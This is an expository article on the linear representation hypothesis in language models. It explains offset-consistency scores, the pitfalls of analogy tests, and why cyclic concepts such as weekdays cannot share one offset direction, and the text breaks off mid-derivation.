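# Cyclic and ordered concepts whose pair offsets rotate: how consistency tests should detect and classify them

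## Pair offsets and the test for a shared direction

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in a vector space. For example, a language model would have one direction for the difference between male and female words and another for the difference between English and French. Interpretability researchers often test the hypothesis by collecting many word pairs that differ in one concept, subtracting one vector from the other in each pair, and checking whether the differences point the same way. The differences roughly match in direction for man and woman and for king and queen. Concepts with ordered values are harder to test this way. The days of the week form a cycle, and the step from one day to the next can be perfectly regular and still change direction at every point. A test for one shared direction then gives a low score, much as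 it would for a concept that the model represents in no orderly way, so researchers need other measurements to tell the two cases apart.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the hypothesis's name in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. A large share of the work they reviewed assumes the hypothesis to justify a method. They separate a strong version (every feature a network uses is a linear direction) from a weak one (some features are), and list the days of the week and the months among the counterexamples to the strong version.

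### Words as vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which recurs in this literature, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and uses 4,096 numbers for each, so each vector is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and they call the vector at a particular layer and token an activation.

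Activations depend on context, unlike older word embeddings such as word2vec, which have one fixed vector per word. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives "bank" and "spring" as examples of words whose single vector must cover several unrelated meanings. In a modern model, the activation at "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about money.

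At the top of the stack the model turns its last vector into a prediction. Every token $y$ in the vocabulary has a second vector for this purpose, its unembedding $\gamma(y)$. If $\lambda(x)$ is the final vector for the context $x$, the probability that $y$ comes next is

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big).$$

A token is more likely when its unembedding has a larger dot product with the final-layer activation. A word like "king" has one unembedding but a separate activation for each layer and context. Researchers compute differences from either kind of vector, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

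To compare directions they use cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Length drops out. In 4,096 dimensions two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.2, which looks feeble, can be a long way from chance.

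An offset is one item's vector minus another's. Suppose that in two dimensions man is at (1, 1), woman at (1, 3), king at (4, 2) and queen at (4, 4). Woman minus man is (0, 2), and so is queen minus king. If queen were at (4, 5) instead, queen minus king would be (0, 3), which has the same direction but is 1.5 times as long. Offsets between real vectors don't match this exactly.

### The claim under test

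Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the claim its usual formal statement. They noticed that people meant at least three things by "linear": that word differences lie along a common line, that a linear probe (a weighted sum of a vector's entries) can read the concept off, or that adding a fixed vector changes the concept in the model's output. Their paper starts from the first sense and connects the other two to it.

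A concept, for them, is a factor that can change while everything else stays as it was, and they restrict themselves to binary concepts such as male⇒female. A counterfactual pair is two words or texts that differ only in the value of that concept, for instance (man, woman) or (king, queen). Write $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ for the two members. The concept $W$ has a direction $\bar\gamma_W$ in the unembedding space if, for every counterfactual pair,

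$$\gamma(Y(1)) - \gamma(Y(0)) = \alpha\,\bar\gamma_W \quad \text{with } \alpha > 0.$$

The factor $\alpha$ can vary in size from pair to pair, so the offsets can differ in length, but its sign must stay the same. The definition requires queen minus king to point in the same direction as woman minus man, not the opposite one.

Why parallel offsets would matter for prediction follows from the formula for next-token probabilities. Take the log of the odds between two candidate words, and the normalising constant cancels:

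$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\,\lambda(x)^\top\bar\gamma_W.$$

When pair offsets share a direction, the same weighted sum of the context vector's entries determines the choice between queen and king and, up to a positive factor, the choice between woman and man. Offsets in scattered directions would require a separate weighted sum for each pair.

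Two vectors are exactly parallel if one is a multiple of the other, which can be checked without measuring angles. Real offsets are at best nearly parallel, and judging how nearly requires a measure of angle. Park and colleagues found that the cosines between offsets can change while the model's probabilities stay exactly the same. This happens if every unembedding $\gamma$ is replaced by $A\gamma + \beta$ and every context vector $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$ and fixed vector $\beta$. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't change either. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the general point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that any such change of coordinates preserves constant offsets and collinearity, while cosines depend on a choice of inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors that defines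 angles and lengths.

The choice that Park and colleagues made is the causal inner product. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely of the other. Male⇒female and English⇒French qualify, because king, queen, roi and reine fill all four combinations; English⇒French and English⇒Russian do not. A causal inner product is one under which the directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal. To find one without listing thousands of concepts, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one such concept carries no information about the other. That leads to

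$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. The derivation leaves one free parameter per dimension, and they set all of these to one for want of a principle that would pick other values. In practice one can multiply every unembedding by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}$, a step known as whitening, and then take ordinary cosines.

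All angles depend on this choice, so an offset cosine of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing which inner product was used. The evidence that this inner product is the right one is also weaker than it first looked. Lee and colleagues cite later work showing that random vectors are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions anyway, and that whitening can make vectors nearly orthogonal even without causal separability.

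Park and colleagues then tested the claim on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, using between 4 and 63 counterfactual pairs for each, with 11 for male⇒female. They could use only words that are single tokens. This excluded "princess", which the model splits into "prin" and "cess", so the whole word has no unembedding. For each pair, they measured how far its offset extends along the mean direction of the other pairs, and they did the same for 100,000 random word pairs. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual offsets aligned with the direction much better than the random ones did. The exception was thing⇒part, as in bus and seats. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, ran the same comparison on 28 pairs of languages in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Most language pairs had a clear direction, while closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish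 had a weaker one that was still above chance.

The theory covers only the final layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, and much interpretability work studies middle layers. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, raise two further objections. A concept such as truthfulness has no single-token pairs, because no one word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Single-token pairs are also ambiguous, since (king, queen) can be read as a k-word and a q-word, or as neighbouring cards in a deck. The card reading makes the field's favourite example of a binary concept one step along an ordered sequence. Their method avoids the single-token restriction by taking offsets between activations on contrasting prompts.

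### Why analogy accuracy is the wrong measure

The oldest evidence for shared directions came from analogies. To complete "debug is to debugging as scream is to ...", one adds the offset of the first pair to the vector for the new word (debugging − debug + scream) and takes the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. Word embeddings did this well enough in 2013 to make the king and queen example famous, but their performance on analogies was uneven. Lee and colleagues cite the GloVe embedding, which scored 75% on analogy tests but under 30% on a larger set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS).

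Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed that a correct answer may have little to do with the offset. Scream and screaming have similar vectors, so adding a short offset to scream gives a point close to both, and the nearest other word may well be screaming whatever the offset's direction. Accuracy therefore depends on which words lie near each other as well as on whether offsets are consistent. Linzen measured this effect with baselines that ignore or reverse the offset. Returning the nearest neighbour of the third word solved 70% of the plural analogies, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it solved 45%.

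Standard practice hides this by excluding the three input words as possible answers. When Linzen allowed them, the nearest word to the sum was the third input word in 93% of cases, so the literal method almost never worked. He also ran every analogy backwards. Reversing an analogy flips the sign of every offset but doesn't change how well the offsets agree, so a measure of offset consistency should stay the same. But accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.17 on US cities and their states, and from 0.90 to 0.53 on common capitals.

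The algebra behind the mixture is short. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, write $o_a = a^*-a$ and $o_b = b^*-b$ for the two offsets and expand the quantity that has to be large for the right answer $b^*$ to win:

$$(b + o_a)\cdot b^* = b\cdot b^* + o_a\cdot o_b + o_a \cdot b.$$

Only the middle term measures how well the two offsets agree. In word2vec embeddings, the largest term is the first, which is just the similarity between the two words in a pair.

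### Scores for offset consistency

The remedy is to compare the offsets directly. Let $d_1, \dots, d_N$ be the offsets of $N$ pairs that stand in the same relation. The simplest summary is the mean pairwise cosine, which Fournier and colleagues call the offset concentration score:

$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}\cos(d_i,d_j).$$

It equals 1 only if all the offsets are exactly parallel and point the same way.

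An alternative is to average the offsets into one estimated direction and compare each offset with that. Done carelessly, this inflates the result, because every offset forms part of the mean to which it is then compared. Fournier and colleagues worked out by how much. If $m$ is the mean pairwise cosine, and each offset has length one before averaging, the average cosine with the mean direction is

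$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N} + \tfrac{N-1}{N}\,m}.$$

With 50 pairs whose offsets have nothing in common ($m = 0$), the score is still 0.14. With seven pairs, one for each step in the days of the week, it would be 0.38, which could look like a respectable score even though it comes from pure noise.

The leave-one-out score removes the bias by comparing each offset with the mean of all the others. Park and colleagues already left out each pair in this way, and Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, turned the procedure into a single number, which they call direction consistency:

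$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos\!\Big(d_k,\ \tfrac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq k} d_j\Big).$$

Their models are vision encoders, networks that turn images into vectors, and a typical offset is the vector of a picture of a 3 minus the vector of a picture of a 2. The formula is not specific to images. The inner mean uses the raw offsets, so long offsets affect it more than short ones, whereas the mean pairwise cosine weights all offsets equally regardless of length.

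The two scores are not on the same scale. Suppose that all offsets have length one and every two of them have the same cosine $c$. The mean of the others then has squared length $\frac{1+(N-2)c}{N-1}$, its dot product with the offset left out is $c$, and the leave-one-out score is

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{\big(1+(N-2)c\big)/(N-1)}},$$

which approaches $\sqrt{c}$ as $N$ grows. For 100 pairs with a mean pairwise cosine of 0.2 it is 0.44. Averaging cancels the idiosyncratic parts of the offsets, and what remains is closer to each of them than they are to one another. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check which of the two they are looking at.

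Sonthalia and colleagues judge whether the cosines are high enough by comparing them with a random-pair baseline. They keep the estimated direction, replace the pairs under evaluation with pairs drawn at random from the pooled images for that concept, and compute the same cosines. They then use a one-sided Welch t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances, to check whether the real pairs score higher, with a stricter threshold the more comparisons they run. For the step from 2 to 3 in handwritten digits, one supervised image classifier scored 0.45 against a baseline near zero. The statistical evidence for a difference is overwhelming, but the alignment is rather loose, since a cosine of 0.45 corresponds to an angle of 63 degrees.

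A random-pair baseline is also too easy to beat. Country names sit in one region of the space and capital cities in another, so the offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction, even if the capital belongs to another country. Fournier and colleagues therefore compare the true offsets with shuffled ones, which keep the first words of a relation and reassign the second words so that no true pair remains. They compute the pairwise cosines within each set, then the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random cosine from the true set exceeds a random one from the shuffled set. The average over 50 shuffles is the pairing consistency score. It is 0.5 when the correct pairing makes no difference and 1 when the true cosines are always higher.

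On BATS, which has forty relations in four broad types, word2vec embeddings gave these averages:

| Type of relation | Mean pairwise cosine, true pairs | Mean pairwise cosine, wrongly matched pairs | Pairing consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (singular to plural) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation (verb to noun in -er) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic (country to capital) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
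| Lexicographic (synonyms, antonyms) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

The encyclopedic relations have a higher mean cosine than the derivational ones, but the wrongly matched pairs show that most of this comes from the words forming two separate clusters. When Fournier and colleagues drew the second words from a different relation of the same broad type, the encyclopedic cosine rose to 0.260, above the value for the real pairs. A positive mean cosine by itself is therefore weak evidence that a model encodes the relation.

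These scores are useful for steering models as well as for testing the hypothesis. To steer a model, engineers add a concept's mean offset to its activations as it generates text, to try to make the text more honest or less flattering, for example. The effect is erratic, but Braun compared 36 datasets of assistant behaviour in Llama 2-7B-Chat and found that steering worked more reliably where the activation differences agreed more closely in direction.

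### Equal offsets and parallel offsets

Two claims of different strength hide behind the phrase "a shared direction". Sonthalia and colleagues set them side by side for a change from value $a$ to value $b$ of a concept. The weaker one is that all the offsets are multiples of one vector. The stronger is that all the offsets are that vector, with the same direction and the same length. In the toy example, queen at (4, 4) satisfies both claims and queen at (4, 5) only the weaker. (Their version of the weaker claim even permits negative multiples, which Park and colleagues exclude. The cosine scores side with Park and colleagues, since a reversed offset drags them down.)

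All the scores in the previous section test only whether offsets are parallel, because a cosine does not depend on length. Offsets can get a perfect leave-one-out score even if one is ten times as long as another. This doesn't matter for a probe, which needs only a direction, but it does matter for a translation, which applies a relation by adding the same vector to every item. If the lengths differ, adding the king-to-queen offset to man will overshoot woman or stop short of it. Anyone claiming that offsets are equal therefore has to report their lengths as well.

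Both the weaker and the stronger claim assume that pairs with the same relation should have offsets along one line. This is reasonable to expect for man and woman, king and queen. But Tuesday minus Monday and Friday minus Thursday also express the same relation, one day forward, and those offsets need not be parallel. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the mean activations of the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B lie in calendar order around a circle, with neighbours 44 to 60 degrees apart.

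## One transition in many contexts, or one relation across many items

A test of whether the offset for "next day" is consistent can be either of two tests. A transition test computes the offset for a single step, such as Monday to Tuesday, in many sentences and compares the results. A relation test compares the offsets for different one-day steps, such as Tuesday minus Monday and Wednesday minus Tuesday. If the seven days have fixed places on a circle, they pass the transition test perfectly because Tuesday minus Monday is the same vector in every sentence, but they fail the relation test because each step points in a different direction.

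The two tests are easy to confuse when the concept is binary. Braun calls a direction universal if it stays the same in every context and language, and illustrates this with a chain of similar offsets from actor and actress through man and woman to the German Mann and Frau. Some links change the language and others change the words. Mixing them is harmless here because gender in these examples has only one transition, male to female, and everything else is context. A concept with seven values has 42 transitions, counting both orders of each pair, and a definition has to specify which of them should agree. The definition Sonthalia and colleagues use requires one direction for each pair of values $a$ and $b$. It doesn't constrain how the direction from Monday to Tuesday relates to the one from Tuesday to Wednesday, so a circle fully satisfies it.

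### Linked pairs

The pairs (man, woman) and (king, queen) have no word in common, but pairs of consecutive days overlap. Tuesday, for example, ends (Monday, Tuesday) and begins (Tuesday, Wednesday).

Linking alone puts "next day" outside the theory of Park and colleagues, which covers binary concepts and assumes that the word determines the concept's value, as "king" determines male. Tuesday would need the value 1 in the pair (Monday, Tuesday) and 0 in the pair (Tuesday, Wednesday). The single transition Monday⇒Tuesday does fit their definition, with (Monday, Tuesday), (lundi, mardi) and (Montag, Dienstag) as its counterfactual pairs. But Monday⇒Tuesday and Tuesday⇒Wednesday can't vary independently, any more than English⇒French and English⇒Russian can, so the causal inner product gives no prediction for the angle between them.

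Linked offsets are also not independent samples. Seven disjoint pairs contain fourteen vectors, and the seven steps of the week contain only seven. Suppose that the items have nothing to do with one another, so that their vectors $a$, $b$, $c$ and so on have length $r$ and are all at right angles. Two offsets from disjoint pairs then have a cosine of 0. Two consecutive offsets share $b$ with opposite signs:

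$$\cos(b-a,\;c-b) = \frac{-\lVert b\rVert^2}{\sqrt{2}\,r\cdot\sqrt{2}\,r} = -\tfrac12.$$

A set with no order at all thus has consecutive offsets 120 degrees apart, and a baseline of zero is wrong for them.

Measurement error has a similar effect. Take items on a perfectly straight line, a distance $s$ apart, and add independent errors with mean squared length $\sigma^2$ to their vectors. An error in Tuesday's vector lengthens one offset in some direction and shortens the next in the same direction. In high dimensions the expected cosines are roughly

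$$\frac{s^2-\sigma^2}{s^2+2\sigma^2}\ \text{(consecutive offsets)}, \qquad \frac{s^2}{s^2+2\sigma^2}\ \text{(disjoint pairs)}.$$

The values are 0.50 and 0.67 when the errors are half as long as a step, and 0 and 0.33 when they are as long as a step. In the second case, a straight line would look like a series of right-angled turns. Researchers can reduce these errors by averaging each item over many prompts before subtracting.

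Two safeguards from the previous section also weaken. The leave-one-out score compares each offset with the mean of the others. When Tuesday minus Monday is left out, the vectors for both days still contribute to that mean through the neighbouring offsets. The shuffled baseline of Fournier and colleagues works only if wrongly matched pairs have no regular relation, but one possible reshuffle of the weekdays pairs every day with the day two later, which is also a regular relation.

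### A table of transitions and contexts

Write $h(i,c)$ for the vector of item $i$ in context $c$, and $d(i,c) = h(i+1,c) - h(i,c)$ for the consecutive offset. The offsets fill a table with a row for each transition and a column for each context:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday → Tuesday | $d(1,1)$ | $d(1,2)$ | $d(1,3)$ |
| Tuesday → Wednesday | $d(2,1)$ | $d(2,2)$ | $d(2,3)$ |
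| Wednesday → Thursday | $d(3,1)$ | $d(3,2)$ | $d(3,3)$ |

A transition test compares cells in the same row. A relation test compares different rows, and should do so within one column, or differences between contexts will get mixed into the result. There are four broad outcomes:

| Agreement within rows | Agreement across rows | Likely structure |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | A straight line with the same direction in every context |
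| High | Low | A fixed arrangement that is not a straight line: a circle, a bent line, a zigzag or an unordered set |
| Low | High | A straight line in each context, whose direction changes with the context |
| Low | Low | Noise, or a curved arrangement whose orientation changes with the context |

High agreement within rows is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose the context simply adds its own vector to that of the item, so that $h(i,c) = m_i + s_c$. Then

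$$d(i,c) = (m_{i+1}+s_c)-(m_i+s_c) = m_{i+1}-m_i,$$

and every row agrees perfectly wherever the points $m_i$ lie. Seven points scattered at random would pass. The transition test shows whether item and context combine by addition, and it carries no information about the shape that the items form.

Pooling all the cells into one score hides the difference. With seven transitions and many contexts, about one in seven comparisons is between cells in the same row. If the mean cosine is 0.9 within rows and 0 across them, the pooled value is about 0.13, which looks like one weak direction even though each of the seven transitions has its own strong direction.

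When both kinds of agreement are low, cosines between offsets can't distinguish noise from a curved shape that rotates with the context, but distances between items can. Rotation leaves these distances unchanged, so the same pattern of distances should recur in every column if the shape is real.

### Weekdays in natural text

Gupta and colleagues ran what amounts to a transition test on ordinary prose. They took 16-token excerpts ending in a weekday from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They used about a third of nearly 50,000 excerpts to find the plane in which the days form a circle, and analysed the remaining 32,799. At first, context seemed to blur the days together, because activations for the same day had a root-mean-square scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius and neighbouring days are only 0.90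 radii apart.

They then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, giving seven versions with the same preceding text. Llama's activations at each word depend only on that word and the ones before it, so the seven versions differ only at the final word. Subtracting their mean removes any shift that all the days share. After this subtraction, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the activations formed seven separate clusters, without any rotation to line them up. Only a small part of this fall is automatic. If the context moved each day independently, subtracting the mean would still leave a scatter of 0.60 radii. The subtraction removed 87% of the variance within days. Context mostly shifts the whole circle, and it also stretches or shrinks the circle somewhat but hardly rotates it.

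Both days in an offset should therefore come from the same context, where the shared shift cancels. If Monday comes from one excerpt and Tuesday from another, their scatters combine to about 0.92 radii, slightly more than the step itself. Two such offsets for the same transition would have an average cosine of about 0.5 in the plane of the circle, compared with roughly 0.9 for offsets from matched contexts. Both cosines are estimates from the scatter, assuming it is equal in all directions. The stretching changes the lengths of the offsets but not their cosines, so the offsets of one transition are parallel across contexts but not equal.

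### Contexts that do more than shift the items

Ordinary web text rarely contains new information about the order of the days, but Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave Llama-3.1-8B contexts that did. They placed the seven days on a ring in a scrambled order and filled the context with pairs of neighbouring days from this ring. With enough examples, the model learned to name valid neighbours. In layer 21, the days' mean activations still formed the calendar circle along the two directions in which they varied most, and they formed the new ring along the next two. The offset from Monday to Tuesday had kept its old component and gained another at right angles to it. If the two components were equally long, the cosine between this offset and the ordinary one would drop to 0.71, even though the calendar circle was intact.

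The arrangement of numbers in a model's activations appears to change orientation from task to task. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, recorded activations for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences for different numerical tasks, including comparisons, sums and neighbouring numbers, using BERT, GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. After the best shift, rotation and rescaling, the arrangements from different tasks matched closely, with a mean disparity of about 0.010, against 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the number labels. But the activations lay largely in different subspaces. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main components of one task typically captured less than 20% of the variance in another, rising to 36–42% between "the number after" and "the number before". A step such as 2 to 3 can therefore point in different directions in two tasks while the numbers keep the same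 arrangement. However, these measures don't compare offsets directly, and the overlap also depends on how activations vary between sentences, so low overlap alone doesn't show how far a particular step turns.

Hu and colleagues also found that, in sentences about odd and even numbers, the two groups are separated along an axis almost perpendicular (88.8 degrees) to the magnitude axis. Adding one therefore moves forward in magnitude and crosses to the other group, with the direction of the crossing alternating at each step. If $s$ is the step in magnitude and $p$ is the gap between the groups, consecutive offsets have cosine $(s^2-p^2)/(s^2+p^2)$, which is 0 when $s = p$. This zigzag would fail a relation test even though the numbers don't lie on a circle.

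*Shape Happens* (2025) also reports that the shapes formed by dates and other expressions of time depend on the task and the prompt. The finding that context only shifts the days therefore holds for the contexts that Gupta and colleagues sampled, and it must be checked again for a new set of prompts.

### Order of mention

A list of facts also has an order, which is independent of what the words mean. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists in which each person eats a different food, then asked what one of them eats. He recorded the activation at the end of the prompt and measured how it changed when the question switched from one fact to another, for example from the first to the second. He calls the average change over many lists an ordinal vector. In the terms used here, the move from first to second is a transition and each list is a context.

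In the transition test, which used lists of two facts with new names, the individual changes had mean cosines with the ordinal vector of 0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.88 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.92 in Llama-3.1-8B. Swapping the two facts while keeping the questions the same reversed the direction, with cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85. The vector therefore tracks the fact's position, not the person's name. Zhou models the activation as a context vector plus a position vector, the same additive form as above. The position vectors explain 66%, 29% and 49% of the variance between questions about the same list, so Zhou's model fits Qwen much better than Gemma.

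Zhou also computed ordinal vectors separately for six kinds of fact, such as what people eat, own or have visited. He calls these kinds "relations", but here they are contexts. Vectors from two different kinds had cosines of 0.79 to 0.96, compared with 0.18 to 0.38 for "mismatched" vectors. Zhou doesn't define "mismatched", but the higher figures average over pairs of positions, so the lower ones presumably compare different transitions, such as first to second with third to fourth.

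Even on that reading, the lower figures do not test "next fact" as a relation. Four positions allow twelve moves, which come in opposite pairs, so the cosines of any one vector with all twelve sum to zero. An average over all the mismatched moves would be slightly negative, so the positive figures must come from a narrower selection or from absolute values. If Zhou compared only forward moves, the average would be 1 for positions on a straight line and 0.13 for positions all equally far apart. Many of these moves are linked because they start or end at the same fact.

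Another of his experiments answers this better. Suppose Alice and Bob share the first fact, and Carol, Dave and Emma follow with one fact each. Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. If the positions were equally spaced on a straight line, adding the vector for "third to fourth" to a question about Carol would move the model one fact forward, from her food to Dave's. In such cases, all three models gave the answer that equal spacing predicts 0.0% of the time and mostly kept their original answer. Vectors that started from the correct position selected the intended fact in 65.3% of cases in Qwen, 34.0% in Gemma and 12.1% in Llama. So each transition has a vector that works across contexts, but no single vector moves the model one fact forward from every position. The steps also differ in length. In lists of eight facts, the last step was only 0.44, 0.13 and 0.25 times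 as long as the first in Qwen, Gemma and Llama.

### From 2 to 3 in images

Results from vision models show how much a transition test depends on the range of contexts. Sonthalia and colleagues tested the step from 2 to 3 in 46 vision encoders, with four types of image: handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Two photographs never differ only in number, so the researchers matched each image of a 2 with a similar image of a 3 of the same type. They used every image only once, which avoids the problems of linked offsets.

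Within one type of image, the offsets agreed better than the random baseline in every test. When the researchers took the direction from one type and compared it with offsets from another, only 46.9% of the tests beat the baseline. The models differed greatly:

| Encoder | Mean cosine within an image type | Mean cosine across types | Pairs of types above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier (ViT-L/16) | 0.45 to 0.59 | 0.03 to 0.05 where detectable | 4 of 12 |
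| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 0.51 to 0.74 | 0.08 to 0.29 | 12 of 12 |
| SigLIP, also trained on images with captions | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.17 to 0.54 | 12 of 12 |

Even a cosine of 0.03 can beat the baseline, but encoders with stronger agreement within types also tended to have stronger agreement across them (a rank correlation of 0.68). In those encoders, a direction learned from one type was better at telling 2s from 3s in another. Testing only handwritten digits would have revealed a direction for 2 to 3 in the supervised classifier, but not that it hardly carries over to fingers or spheres.

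The only number step in the study is 2 to 3. An encoder that places numbers on a straight line could produce the same scores as one that places them on a curve. Telling the two apart would require offsets for further steps, such as 3 to 4 and 4 to 5.

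## Why a relation that returns to its start has no shared direction

Seven steps of "next day" lead from Monday back to Monday. This alone prevents the relation from having a single offset, whatever the model and its training data. Dai (2020) proved this in *Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result*, using the weekdays to show that differences between word vectors can't represent every relation between words.

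### Dai's theorem

The proof starts from a definition. A vector $v$ represents a relation if every pair in the relation has exactly $v$ as its offset. With $x_1, \dots, x_7$ for the vectors of Monday to Sunday, "next day" has such a vector if

$$x_2 - x_1 = x_3 - x_2 = \dots = x_7 - x_6 = x_1 - x_7 = v.$$

Following one relation by another then adds their vectors, because the middle term cancels: $(x_3-x_2)+(x_2-x_1)=x_3-x_1$. If "one day later" has the vector $v$, "two days later" must have the vector $2v$, "three days later" $3v$, and so on. Seven steps bring every day back to itself, and the offset between a day and itself is zero, so $7v = 0$ and $v = 0$.

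A zero offset for "next day" puts all seven days at the same point, because each day coincides with the one before it. It also gives "next day" and "two days later" the same vector, and Dai counts relations as well represented only if different relations have different vectors.

The step from $7v=0$ to $v=0$ holds for real and complex numbers, but it would fail in arithmetic modulo 7, where seven ones add up to zero. The same proof works for every relation that returns to its start after a fixed number of steps greater than one. Mathematicians call this number the relation's order. Dai's other examples are months (order 12), hours (24) and antonyms (2).

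Dai also explains the result through word frequencies. On one account of word2vec, a word's vector lists the log probabilities of other words appearing near it, so an offset is a list of log ratios. Suppose some context word is twice as likely near Tuesday as near Monday. If the offset were constant, the word would also be twice as likely near Wednesday as near Tuesday, and so on through the week. After seven steps, the sequence returns to Monday, and the word would have to be 128 times as likely near Monday as it is near Monday, which is impossible.

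### Antonyms and other relations of order two

Opposites form the shortest cycle, which has two steps. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) argues that if adding $v$ turns "big" into "small" and adding it again turns "small" back into "big", then $2v=0$.

Researchers working on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts linking one item to another, met this problem before Dai. TransE, a well-known method, gives each item a vector and treats each relation as a translation. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *RotatE* that a symmetric relation such as marriage then gets a zero vector, which pushes the vectors of spouses together. *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) raises the same objection for antonyms and synonyms.

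Male⇒female avoids the problem because Park and colleagues order every binary concept. Their pairs always run from male to female, and the antonyms in small⇒big, one of their 27 concepts, also have a fixed order. The relation "opposite sex" would contain both (king, queen) and (queen, king), whose offsets point in opposite directions. So researchers can give a two-valued concept a shared direction by always putting the same value first. This doesn't work for the weekdays, because reversing every pair turns "next day" into "previous day", which is also a cycle.

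### Parallel offsets instead of equal ones

Dai's definition requires identical offsets, whereas the usual tests require only parallel ones. Dai anticipates the objection that a relation should perhaps correspond to a direction, not a vector, because word2vec compares vectors by cosine. Dai replies that the cyclic examples still hold, because directions form a kind of vector space in which positive multiples of a vector count as the same.

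The conclusion is right but the argument isn't. One can't add directions without knowing lengths: a walk east followed by a walk north can end up anywhere between the two. Composition therefore no longer amounts to addition, and the original proof breaks down. A more direct argument repairs it. Write $d_i$ for the offset from day $i$ to the next. Each day's vector appears in these offsets once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so for any seven vectors at all

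$$d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_7 = 0.$$

If every offset is a positive multiple of one vector, $d_i=\alpha_i v$, then $(\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_7)\,v=0$. Positive numbers can't add up to zero, so $v$ must be zero. This rules out a shared direction in the sense Park and colleagues define.

Dai extends the reply to lines, where negative multiples also count as the same, but the cyclic argument fails there. If the days are equally spaced along a straight line, six offsets equal $v$ and the one from Sunday to Monday equals $-6v$, so all seven lie along one line. The offsets for "two days later" lie along it too, so the relations are still not distinct in Dai's sense, but this isn't because the days form a cycle, since the same is true of "next year" and "two years later", and years never repeat. A test that ignored signs, for instance by averaging absolute cosines, would give this arrangement a perfect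 score of 1.

### The scores on a complete cycle

The zero sum also determines the leave-one-out score. The offsets other than $d_k$ add up to $-d_k$, so for a cycle of $n$ items

$$\cos\!\Big(d_k,\ \tfrac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne k}d_j\Big)=\cos\!\Big(d_k,\ -\tfrac{1}{n-1}d_k\Big)=-1.$$

Every pair scores exactly −1, wherever the items lie, as long as no two consecutive items coincide. A vector and its opposite have a cosine of −1 under any inner product, so changing the inner product or whitening the vectors first does not affect the score.

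The score does not even depend on the order of the days. If a researcher shuffles the second words, for example by pairing Monday with Thursday and Tuesday with Saturday, each day still occurs once as a first word and once as a second word. The offsets still sum to zero, and every pair still scores −1 as long as no day is paired with itself. A shuffled baseline would therefore give the same score as the true calendar.

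The exact value requires each day to have the same vector in both of its pairs, as it does when researchers use centroids, the mean activations over many prompts. If they take Tuesday from one sentence for the first pair and from another for the second, the offsets no longer cancel. If each vector has an independent error half as long as a step, the expected score for seven days in a high-dimensional space rises to about −0.41.

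Common procedures can hide this result. A perfect cycle fails the one-sided test of Sonthalia and colleagues, just as a concept with no direction would. Researchers who average all the offsets without leaving one out get a zero vector, which has no direction. In practice, rounding errors give the average an arbitrary direction, so cosines with it are meaningless.

The mean pairwise cosine depends on the lengths of the steps. If they are all equal, the offsets still sum to zero after rescaling to length one. Call these rescaled offsets $u_i$ and their mean pairwise cosine $m$. Expanding the squared length of their sum gives

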